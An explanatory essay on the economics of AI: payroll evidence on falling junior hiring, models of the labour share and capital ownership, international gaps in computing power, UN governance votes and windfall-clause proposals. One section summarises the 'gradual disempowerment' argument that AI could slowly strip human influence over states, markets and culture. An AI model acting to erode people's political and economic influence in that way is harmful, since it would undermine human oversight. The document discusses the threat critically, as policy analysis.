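Companies spend tens of billions of dollars on a single data centre because they expect to sell the work its machines will do, some of which people now do for a living. When an employer buys an AI system instead of hiring a trainee, the employer and the seller both get what they wanted. The graduate who would have got the job had no say, and the money that would have been her wage goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. Economists have looked for this effect first among young workers because firms often cut hiring before they dismiss anyone.

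### A gap in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company that handles the wages of more than 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up. Software developers rank high and electricians rank low.

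OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and had grown by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have stood at 110% of their 2022 level instead of 89%. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, they were 19% short. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has grown. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a different method that adjusts for shocks to individual firms.)

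These figures mostly reflect employers hiring fewer beginners, not a fifth of young people in exposed jobs losing them. The rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell. Growth in other occupations made up for most of the loss, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, while employment for all ages combined rose by about 6%. Base pay changed at nearly the same rate in exposed and other jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

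The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of Claude hand a task over to the model or work on it with the model. Employment growth for the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, and the effect shrank with age. Working with the model had no significant link to young people's employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson's explanation, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is that language models learn what people have written down, which is also most of what new graduates know, while experienced workers know things that aren't in any textbook.

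But the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. If something else hurt graduates in these years, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But language models do best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, so adjusting for education may also remove part of that effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

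Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic. By mid-2020 they had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and they have since lost about 30. A large part of the fall therefore only reversed the boom, but the remaining 17 points took them below their pre-pandemic position, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond ADP's clients, who tend to be large employers. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The decline therefore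 looks real for young people in white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole economy.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the same jobs became remote in these years. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. A firm hires a beginner partly for what she will be able to do later. If she works from home, she takes up more of a senior colleague's time and learns more slowly, so the firm has more reason to hire someone experienced.

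The study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work and AI, when analysed separately, each seemed to explain a fall in the junior share of new hires. One standard deviation more exposure to remote work went with a fall of 1.69 percentage points in that share, and the same increase in AI exposure went with a fall of 1.34 points. In a calculation that included both, the figure for remote work dropped only to 1.42 points, while the figure for AI dropped to 0.41.

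The effects of AI and remote work are difficult to separate because they affect nearly the same occupations. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Separating the effects therefore depends heavily on the exceptions, such as bank tellers and receptionists, who are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, and therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler could observe which firms had offered remote work, but had no equally good record of which firms had adopted AI. They concluded from simulations that the measure of AI exposure would have to be implausibly poor to have produced their result.

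Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison on their payroll records, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The gap between the most and least exposed groups narrowed only slightly, from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. The studies seem to disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler's hiring data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles and classify jobs by seniority, whereas the payroll records classify workers by age and run to mid-2026.

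The timing suggests that remote work, rather than AI, caused the initial decline. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and not to AI. However, a different cause may have kept the gap growing for another four years. Both explanations could be right if, as Deming's title suggests, remote work broke junior jobs into separate written tasks that were easier to give to a machine. In that case, a calculation that treats the two as rival causes will attribute some losses to remote work that required both.

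### No jump in graduate unemployment

If employers had stopped hiring beginners altogether, graduates should have had unusual trouble finding work in 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of official US unemployment figures. It covered people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. Because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, the paper compared June to August 2026 with the same months of earlier years.

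Unemployment among young US college graduates was 7.3%, between the 6.3% recorded in 2022 and the 7.8% recorded in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who want a job but have stopped looking, whom official figures leave out. Including them raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

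This is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, even though the programming job is gone. She may earn and learn less, but the unemployment rate will not reflect that. The survey also includes too few recent graduates to rule out a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show, and Infobae reports that they warned later graduates could fare worse.

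The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives another reason to doubt that AI is behind the rise in young people's unemployment. Unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. A weak labour market would also raise unemployment in both groups. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, has also observed that the firms that spend the most on AI subscriptions hire the most, though a growing firm would probably do more of both anyway.

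None of these studies isolates the effect of AI, because none compares firms that are alike except in whether they adopted it. They support the narrower claim that large employers have cut back on hiring beginners in white-collar jobs that AI can partly do, and that AI is probably one of the reasons. They also provide little evidence about who receives the money a firm saves.

### How automation moves income to owners

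In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a list of tasks. Each task goes to workers or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply, and the income from it goes to the worker or the machine's owner.

Suppose an economy's production consists of 100 tasks, each receiving an equal share of spending, and people do 65 of them. The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is then 65%. If machines take over 13 of those tasks, the labour share falls to 52%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *displacement effect*. Total pay need not fall, because cheaper production lets people buy more of everything, including what workers still make. But output has to rise by a quarter (65/52 = 1.25) to keep total pay the same.

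Whether it rises that much depends on how much the machines save. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just cheap enough to replace a worker but hardly raise output. A plausible example is an automated telephone line that annoys customers and costs slightly less than the staff it replaced. Workers as a whole may therefore be better off with a highly productive machine than a mediocre one, provided there is still plenty of work it can't do.

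The labour share can also recover if people find new tasks for which they are better suited than machines. If 20 such tasks are added to the example, people do 72 of the 120 tasks, and the labour share rises to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the effects of displacement and new tasks roughly cancelled each other out in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but that displacement has had a considerably larger effect than new tasks since the late 1980s.

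### Why the elasticity of substitution decides the matter

A more compact model shows what happens when machines become more plentiful. Economists often use the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

- *Y* is total output.
- *K* is capital, such as machines, buildings and software.
- *L* is labour.
- *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production.
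- σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker.

The formula does not work at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches a simpler function in which the shares never change. In a competitive market, each factor earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is then

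capital income / labour income = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ).

Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and capital per worker then grows eightfold. The ratio of capital's income to labor's starts at 35/65, or 0.54. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, and the ratio doubles to 1.08 because the cube root of 8 is 2. Capital's share becomes 1.08/2.08, or 52%. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is −1/4, the ratio falls to 0.32, and capital's share drops to 24%. The last three columns compare each quantity with its starting level.

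| σ | Capital's share | Output per worker | Wage | Earnings of one unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24% | × 1.84 | × 2.15 | × 0.16 |
| 1 | 35% | × 2.07 | × 2.07 | × 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 52% | × 2.46 | × 1.82 | × 0.46 |

There are eight times as many machines, but each one earns less because machines are no longer scarce. How much less depends on the elasticity, σ. When σ is 0.8, each unit of capital earns 16% of what it did, so capital's total income rises to only 1.28 times its original level and grows more slowly than wages. When σ is 1.5, capital's income rises to more than three and a half times its original level.

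A haulage firm with one driver gets little from buying eight lorries because seven stand idle, and the driver can ask for a raise. If the lorries drive themselves, all eight can run, and the driver loses her bargaining power. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily capital can replace labour in this way. When σ is below 1, people remain a bottleneck, so even unlimited capital could not raise output per worker beyond a fixed ceiling (5.6 times its starting level when σ is 0.8). When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and capital's share of income approaches 100% as capital grows.

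Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from past data are below 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert et al., 2022) puts it at about 0.3 after correcting for publication bias. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) puts it at about 1.25. If the lower estimates held in future, owners would have reason to worry about accumulating too much capital. But these studies measured machines that needed people to operate them, so they are weak evidence about a future in which AI might operate the machines.

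Wages rise in every row of the table, even where labour's share falls, because the model holds technology fixed and only adds more machines. Wages fall only if machines take over work that people were doing, which raises *a*. The danger for workers comes from the two changes together, since AI could take over some tasks and also make it easier to replace people in the rest.

### The labour share and the ownership of capital

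The US labour share has already fallen. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was about 54% of output in the non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. For most of the second half of the twentieth century it was above 60%. AI cannot explain much of the fall, because most of it happened before language models were useful to employers. Economists also blame foreign competition, the growth of a few very profitable firms and weak unions. The figure depends on difficult choices, such as how much of a self-employed plumber's income to count as pay for work.

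A falling labour share increases inequality only if a few people own most of the capital, as they do now. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households held about 87% of household-owned company shares and mutual funds in 2025, and the poorer half held about 1%. These figures exclude most workplace pensions, which spread ownership somewhat more widely.

To see how much ownership matters, suppose the richest tenth receive 87% of income from capital and 30% of income from work. When capital's share of total income rises from 35% to 52%, as in the example with σ at 1.5, the richest tenth's share rises from 50% to 60%. If everyone owned an equal amount of capital, the same shift would reduce their share from 23% to 20%, because high salaries would make up less of total income. This is the reasoning behind proposals for public funds that would own company shares on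 everyone's behalf.

### If machines could do everything

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe two ways AI could increase inequality. Its inventors may collect large profits, and it may change what workers and owners of capital earn even if the inventors make no unusual profit. The second effect is more serious if machines can do all the work. If a machine can do a job for $4 an hour, no employer will pay a person $40 for the same result, and the machine's price could fall below what a person needs to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but markets don't make them do so.

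Restrepo reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing power can eventually perform all economically valuable work. Machines then take over any work essential to growth, and a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace her. That could be a good wage if computing power stays valuable. But labour's share of income can still shrink, because computing power can keep growing while the number of people does not. If one unit of computing power can replace one worker, labour receives 1% of income when there are 99 units per worker and 0.1% when there are 999. Output would then hardly change if everyone stopped working, which is what the title refers to.

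In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel consider what this would mean for wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless taxes or disasters interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. If machines can replace workers, that correction disappears. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and a rich family reinvests 90% of its returns while a poorer one reinvests 30%. Their wealth grows by 9% and 3% a year. After 50 years, the ratio of the rich family's wealth to the poorer family's has grown 17-fold, and the poorer family has no wages to help it catch up. Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital heavily, preferably worldwide, because it can move between countries.

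Other economists are sceptical, usually because they doubt that full automation will happen or that it would leave people with nothing to sell. The history of new work supports them. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. New work may also be slow to appear in the statistics. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines why job losses show up before job creation. It uses census data on American firms since 1978 and finds that cohorts of new firms keep about 80% of the jobs they start with. A study that follows only established firms would miss those jobs. The payroll study may have the same gap, since its main results come from firms that were in the sample throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has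 few very small clients.

However, we can't tell from the record what would happen if machines learned new tasks as fast as people do. In 1940, a person had to be trained to do newly invented work because no machine could do it. If a machine could do it from the first day, new work would add to the income of the machine's owner. The creation of new tasks is therefore a good reason to doubt that full automation is near, but it gives us little reason to think full automation would be harmless.

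Falling prices are a better consolation for workers. If labour's share of income fell from 65% to 5% while the economy grew twentyfold, workers together could still buy over 50% more than they can now. But not everything would get cheaper. Land in good locations is limited, and richer owners of capital can outbid workers for it. Average pay is also a poor guide to how someone would fare if their particular skill had lost its value.

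Competition should help too, because rival AI companies would have to pass their savings on to customers, reducing the exceptional profits in Korinek and Stiglitz's first channel. But the CES example already assumes perfect competition, and capital's share still rises to 52%. Owners of chips, power stations and land would earn an ordinary return on a very large amount of capital.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that people may want some things done by other people. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and an audience may want to watch a human play the violin even when a machine plays better. If customers always spent a fifth of their income on such services, and all of it went to the people providing them, labour's share could never fall below 20%. These tasks would be impossible to automate because a person is part of what the customer is buying. Nobody knows how much of total spending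 would go to them, and the amount would depend on what owners liked, since they would have most of the money.

### Whether states would still listen

Even a generous income might not protect people who had no other influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could slowly remove human influence over the economy, culture and the state, to the point of an existential catastrophe. The argument doesn't depend on hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Each system could do what its owner asked, and replacing each person could make sense for the organisation that chose to do it.

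Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they cannot function without them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies and soldiers who will obey orders. It therefore has reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy and worry about a general strike. If machines do the work and taxes on their owners pay for the state, a government can ignore its citizens with fewer consequences for itself. If it taxes wages and profits at the same rate, about two-thirds of that revenue comes from work when labour's share of income is 65%, but only 5% does when the share is 5%.

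The changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for rules that favour it, and a state that depends on their taxes will find it hard to refuse. Governments could face the same competitive pressure as firms, since one that kept slower human officials on principle might fall behind its rivals. Countries without large AI companies could lose income from work and have no such companies to tax.

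Oil states offer a rough comparison. Governments funded by oil often depend less on their citizens' consent than those funded by taxes, and many are authoritarian. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, so institutions that people build while they have bargaining power may last after they lose some of it. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet politicians rarely ignore them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still need most other people, and that nobody yet knows whether voting would protect people in a state that needs almost none of them.

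*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines this paper and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption is questionable because millions of people who had lost their incomes would still have votes for some time, and could use them to slow the technology down, as opponents of data centres have tried to do in Texas. Companies would also lose customers who could no longer afford their products, although they might sell to other companies or richer buyers instead.

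Another objection is that people with their own aligned AI systems would notice what was happening and could ask for advice on protecting their interests. This would help, but people can understand a collective action problem without being able to solve it, and a poorer citizen's assistant would have to argue against better systems used by a company or a ministry.

The argument therefore depends on political claims that labour statistics cannot yet confirm. The payroll records do not show losses of work near the scale it requires. Still, the argument does reveal a weakness in plans to replace lost wages with public payments, because people who can't withdraw their labour have one less way to make a government keep paying.

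## The gap between countries in computing power and use of AI

Governments need tax revenue to replace lost wages with public payments, and most of the companies that earn money from AI are in the United States and China. Even in China, the six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In other countries, people may lose work to systems that foreign companies own and run abroad, and their governments may have little power to tax those companies' profits.

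### Where the chips are

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. In *H100-equivalents*, a common unit of AI computing power based on a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, the American systems came to 850,000, the Chinese to 110,000 and the European Union's to 50,000. The American lead is larger in H100-equivalents than in the performance shares because the unit gives more weight to chips that can calculate at lower precision. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity in March 2025, so one missing system could change the shares, though they checked the country figures against other data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because information about Chinese computing is scarce.

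In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to all other countries. The method differs from that of earlier estimates, so the lower shares for the United States and China are not evidence of a trend. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so the United States has roughly 30 times as much of this computing power per person as China and 75 times as much as the remaining countries. Those countries include rich ones such as Japan and Germany, so the poorest have far less than that average.

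American export controls explain part of China's position. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power through 2025, but its range for the smuggled amount runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Location matters less for access than these shares suggest, because a company in Lagos can rent chips in Virginia. The rent still goes to the owners, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Model development is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all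 the computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. However, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A country can therefore earn a lot from AI without developing the models, though few countries besides Taiwan could do so by making these chips.

### Who uses AI

AI use is spread more evenly across countries than chips are. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The rate was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 64%, and was 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. So a country can use AI heavily without building leading models, and Americans use it much less than their country's share of the chips would suggest.

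Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per person. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.57, the United States 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person (10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.2).

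OpenAI's figures look more encouraging. By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But the gap in use between countries can still widen when the faster growth starts from a low base. If use rises from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 40% to 60% in a rich one, it quadruples in the poor country, but the gap grows from 39 percentage points to 56.

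Each company's data also have gaps. Microsoft measures activity on its own products and adjusts for other devices, a method that is least reliable where people mostly use phones. It also counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who works with AI all day. Anthropic's product, Claude, attracts programmers, so countries with many software companies score highly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China, and none of the three companies can say much about the hundreds of millions of people who use Chinese apps.

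### How automation could widen the gap

Several poor countries began to grow richer by selling cheap labour, in factories and later in offices. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced jobs. AI can threaten such jobs even when it makes workers more productive.

Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour to process. An American earns $20 an hour and a Filipina earns $5, but managing the work at a distance costs $6 per claim. Sending it abroad saves $15 in wages, or $9 after the cost of distance. Now an AI system cuts the time to 18 minutes in both countries. The saving in wages falls to $4.50, which no longer covers the $6, and the insurer brings the work home. In general, offshoring pays only if

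hours per task × difference in hourly wages > cost of distance per task.

AI reduces the savings from lower wages by cutting the hours of work. It may also reduce the cost of distance, for example by translating documents or checking work automatically. If that cost fell to $3, the claims would stay in Manila. Full automation removes the wage advantage altogether, because no hours of work remain.

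Who gets the savings from replacing workers with AI depends on who employed them. If a Kenyan company replaces $10,000 of bookkeeping with a $2,000 subscription to an American AI service, $2,000 leaves Kenya and $8,000 stays there as profit or lower prices. Kenya as a whole may gain, although the bookkeepers lose. If a foreign bank uses AI to replace $10,000 of back-office work it used to buy in Kenya, the country loses the full $10,000 and gets none of the savings. Kenya's government also loses the tax on those wages, and under most tax treaties it can tax a foreign AI company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in the country. Countries that export the kind of office work AI does well are therefore most at risk.

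Poor countries also have more trouble using AI to make up the loss. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimates that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025 but only 23% in low-income ones. People who are online still need to read well and know enough about a subject to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

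Using AI can cost more in some languages than in others. Models process text in *tokens*, which are pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. The extra tokens also make answers slower. Developers can reduce this gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than its predecessor for a sample in Gujarati. The shortage of training text in languages that few people use online is harder to fix.

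### Two forecasts of divergence

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, includes three of these differences in a model of the world economy: how much of a country's output comes from industries that AI can improve, how well prepared the country is to adopt AI (including its digital infrastructure, skills and regulation), and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. It estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

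Even if AI raises output more than twice as much in rich countries as in poor ones, the effect on the income gap depends on how large those gains are. If AI raised output over ten years by 4% in rich countries and 2% in poor ones (illustrative figures), the ratio of rich-country to poor-country income would grow by about 2%. A poor country that grew one percentage point a year faster than a rich one for other reasons would reduce the ratio by about 9% over the same period. In this example, AI would slow the poor country's catch-up but not reverse it. The model treats AI as a boost to productivity, so it does not cover a world in which machines can do almost all work and there is little demand for poor countries' labour.

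The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried. Its report on Asia and the Pacific, *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), takes its title from the period after the Industrial Revolution when a few countries pulled far ahead of the rest. The UNDP argues that AI could end a decades-long decline in inequality between countries because they start with such different infrastructure, skills and governments. It also thinks AI could add around 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth, which would make output about 22% higher after a decade. If only well-prepared countries got this boost, they would pull ahead of the others by that much, about ten times the effect in the example above. The warning therefore depends partly on the UNDP's high hopes for AI, since poor countries would miss out on less if the gains were small.

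### The case for catching up

A country can benefit from AI models without training its own. Some developers publish *open models*, which anyone can download and run, and small ones are getting better. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte each, its 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A university or hospital could run such a model without sending its data abroad or paying for each answer. However, the benchmarks don't cover all kinds of work, and the institution would still have to buy the card and have reliable electricity. Low prices do seem to affect what people use. Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot built on open models, was two to four times as high in Africa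 as elsewhere.

AI may also help most where expertise is scarce. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. The assistant also improved the English of agents outside the United States. This is good evidence that AI can pass on skills, but not that the Philippines will gain. If the number of problems stays the same, resolving 15% more per hour reduces the hours of work needed by 13%.

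The pattern may not hold outside such closely managed jobs. In a trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. It had no effect on average, but results improved for owners whose businesses were already doing well and worsened for those who were struggling. Unlike a support agent, who gets a suggested reply to a specific complaint, an owner has to decide which question to ask and which advice to ignore. The stronger owners may have benefited because they already had the judgement to do this.

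Historical evidence gives some support to both sides. Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied the spread of technologies over two centuries and found that new ones have reached poor countries after shorter and shorter delays, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened. This is a reason to be cautious about counts of chatbot users, because AI has already reached almost everywhere with an internet connection, and its effect on incomes depends on how much productive work people do with it.

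### What governments have done

Some governments buy chips and share them. India's national AI programme had gathered about 38,000 by late 2025 and rents them to start-ups and researchers for less than a dollar an hour each. India has almost 18% of the world's people, but even if all these chips were H100s, they would be only about 0.2% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The European Union is also opening public supercomputers to smaller companies. Such programmes can pay for models in neglected languages, but they are far too small to serve a whole population. A poor country would probably gain more from spending the money on electricity and internet access, unless it has reason to fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off. American export controls give some countries that reason.

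Poor countries have also sought a say in the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, called the full inclusion of developing countries "key", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The dialogue has little power. An earlier draft called for governments to negotiate a declaration, but under the final terms the co-chairs of the second meeting, in New York in 2027, only consult governments on "common understandings", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

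The consensus did not hold in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members over strong objections from the United States, AP (2026) reported. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*.

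A much closer vote followed on 25 November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russian accounts give 42 abstentions and date the vote to 24 November. The draft supports the panel and the dialogue and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Brazil, India and China voted for it (72news.ru, *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026).

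The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia said the draft did not create duplicate processes, and its deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western objections as pretexts for delay.

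The procedural explanation is more believable for the Europeans, who had voted for the panel in February, than for the United States, which had opposed it. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that asked for much the same help, with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), so it would be wrong to count the 57 as opponents of helping poor countries. The sponsor probably mattered this time, as did the wording.

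The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December. Even if it passes, the resolution cannot require anyone to share chips or pay for an internet connection. Zambia, one of the countries the draft is meant to help, abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

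## Proposals to share the gains: windfall clauses, public funds and taxes

To share the gains from AI, a company could promise part of its future profits, or a government could take a stake in the company or tax what it owns, earns or sells. These proposals matter most if income shifts from workers to owners of capital, which might happen if machines take over much of the work people now do.

### A promise made before the profits exist

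A *windfall clause* is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested measuring a company's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe a higher rate on each successive slice, as people do with income tax. They gave these rates as an illustration:

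| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on that slice |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. World output today is more than $110 trillion, so the 20% rate would start at a profit of over $1.1 trillion a year, far more than any company earns.

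The same rates would raise much less if profits were split among competing companies. One company with profits equal to 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would make the same total profit but owe only 0.08% between them, a twentieth as much. The clause therefore insures against one or two companies taking nearly all the gains, but would do little about a broader shift of income from workers to owners.

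O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company might sign because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. They suppose that the company in the example has a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and would then pay $488 billion every year. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. Their formula takes 10% off the value for each year of waiting, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 each year and gives about $1.1 billion. A large company could afford either amount, though both exceed the $414 million in cash that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015 (also in 2010 dollars).

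In return for signing a windfall clause, the company would get goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring researchers, and perhaps some protection from governments that might otherwise tax or seize its assets. These benefits would start decades before any large payment. But if the company later thought it had a 10% chance of success and only 15 years to wait, the expected cost of the same payments would be about $130 billion. Companies are therefore most likely to sign while they doubt they will ever have to pay.

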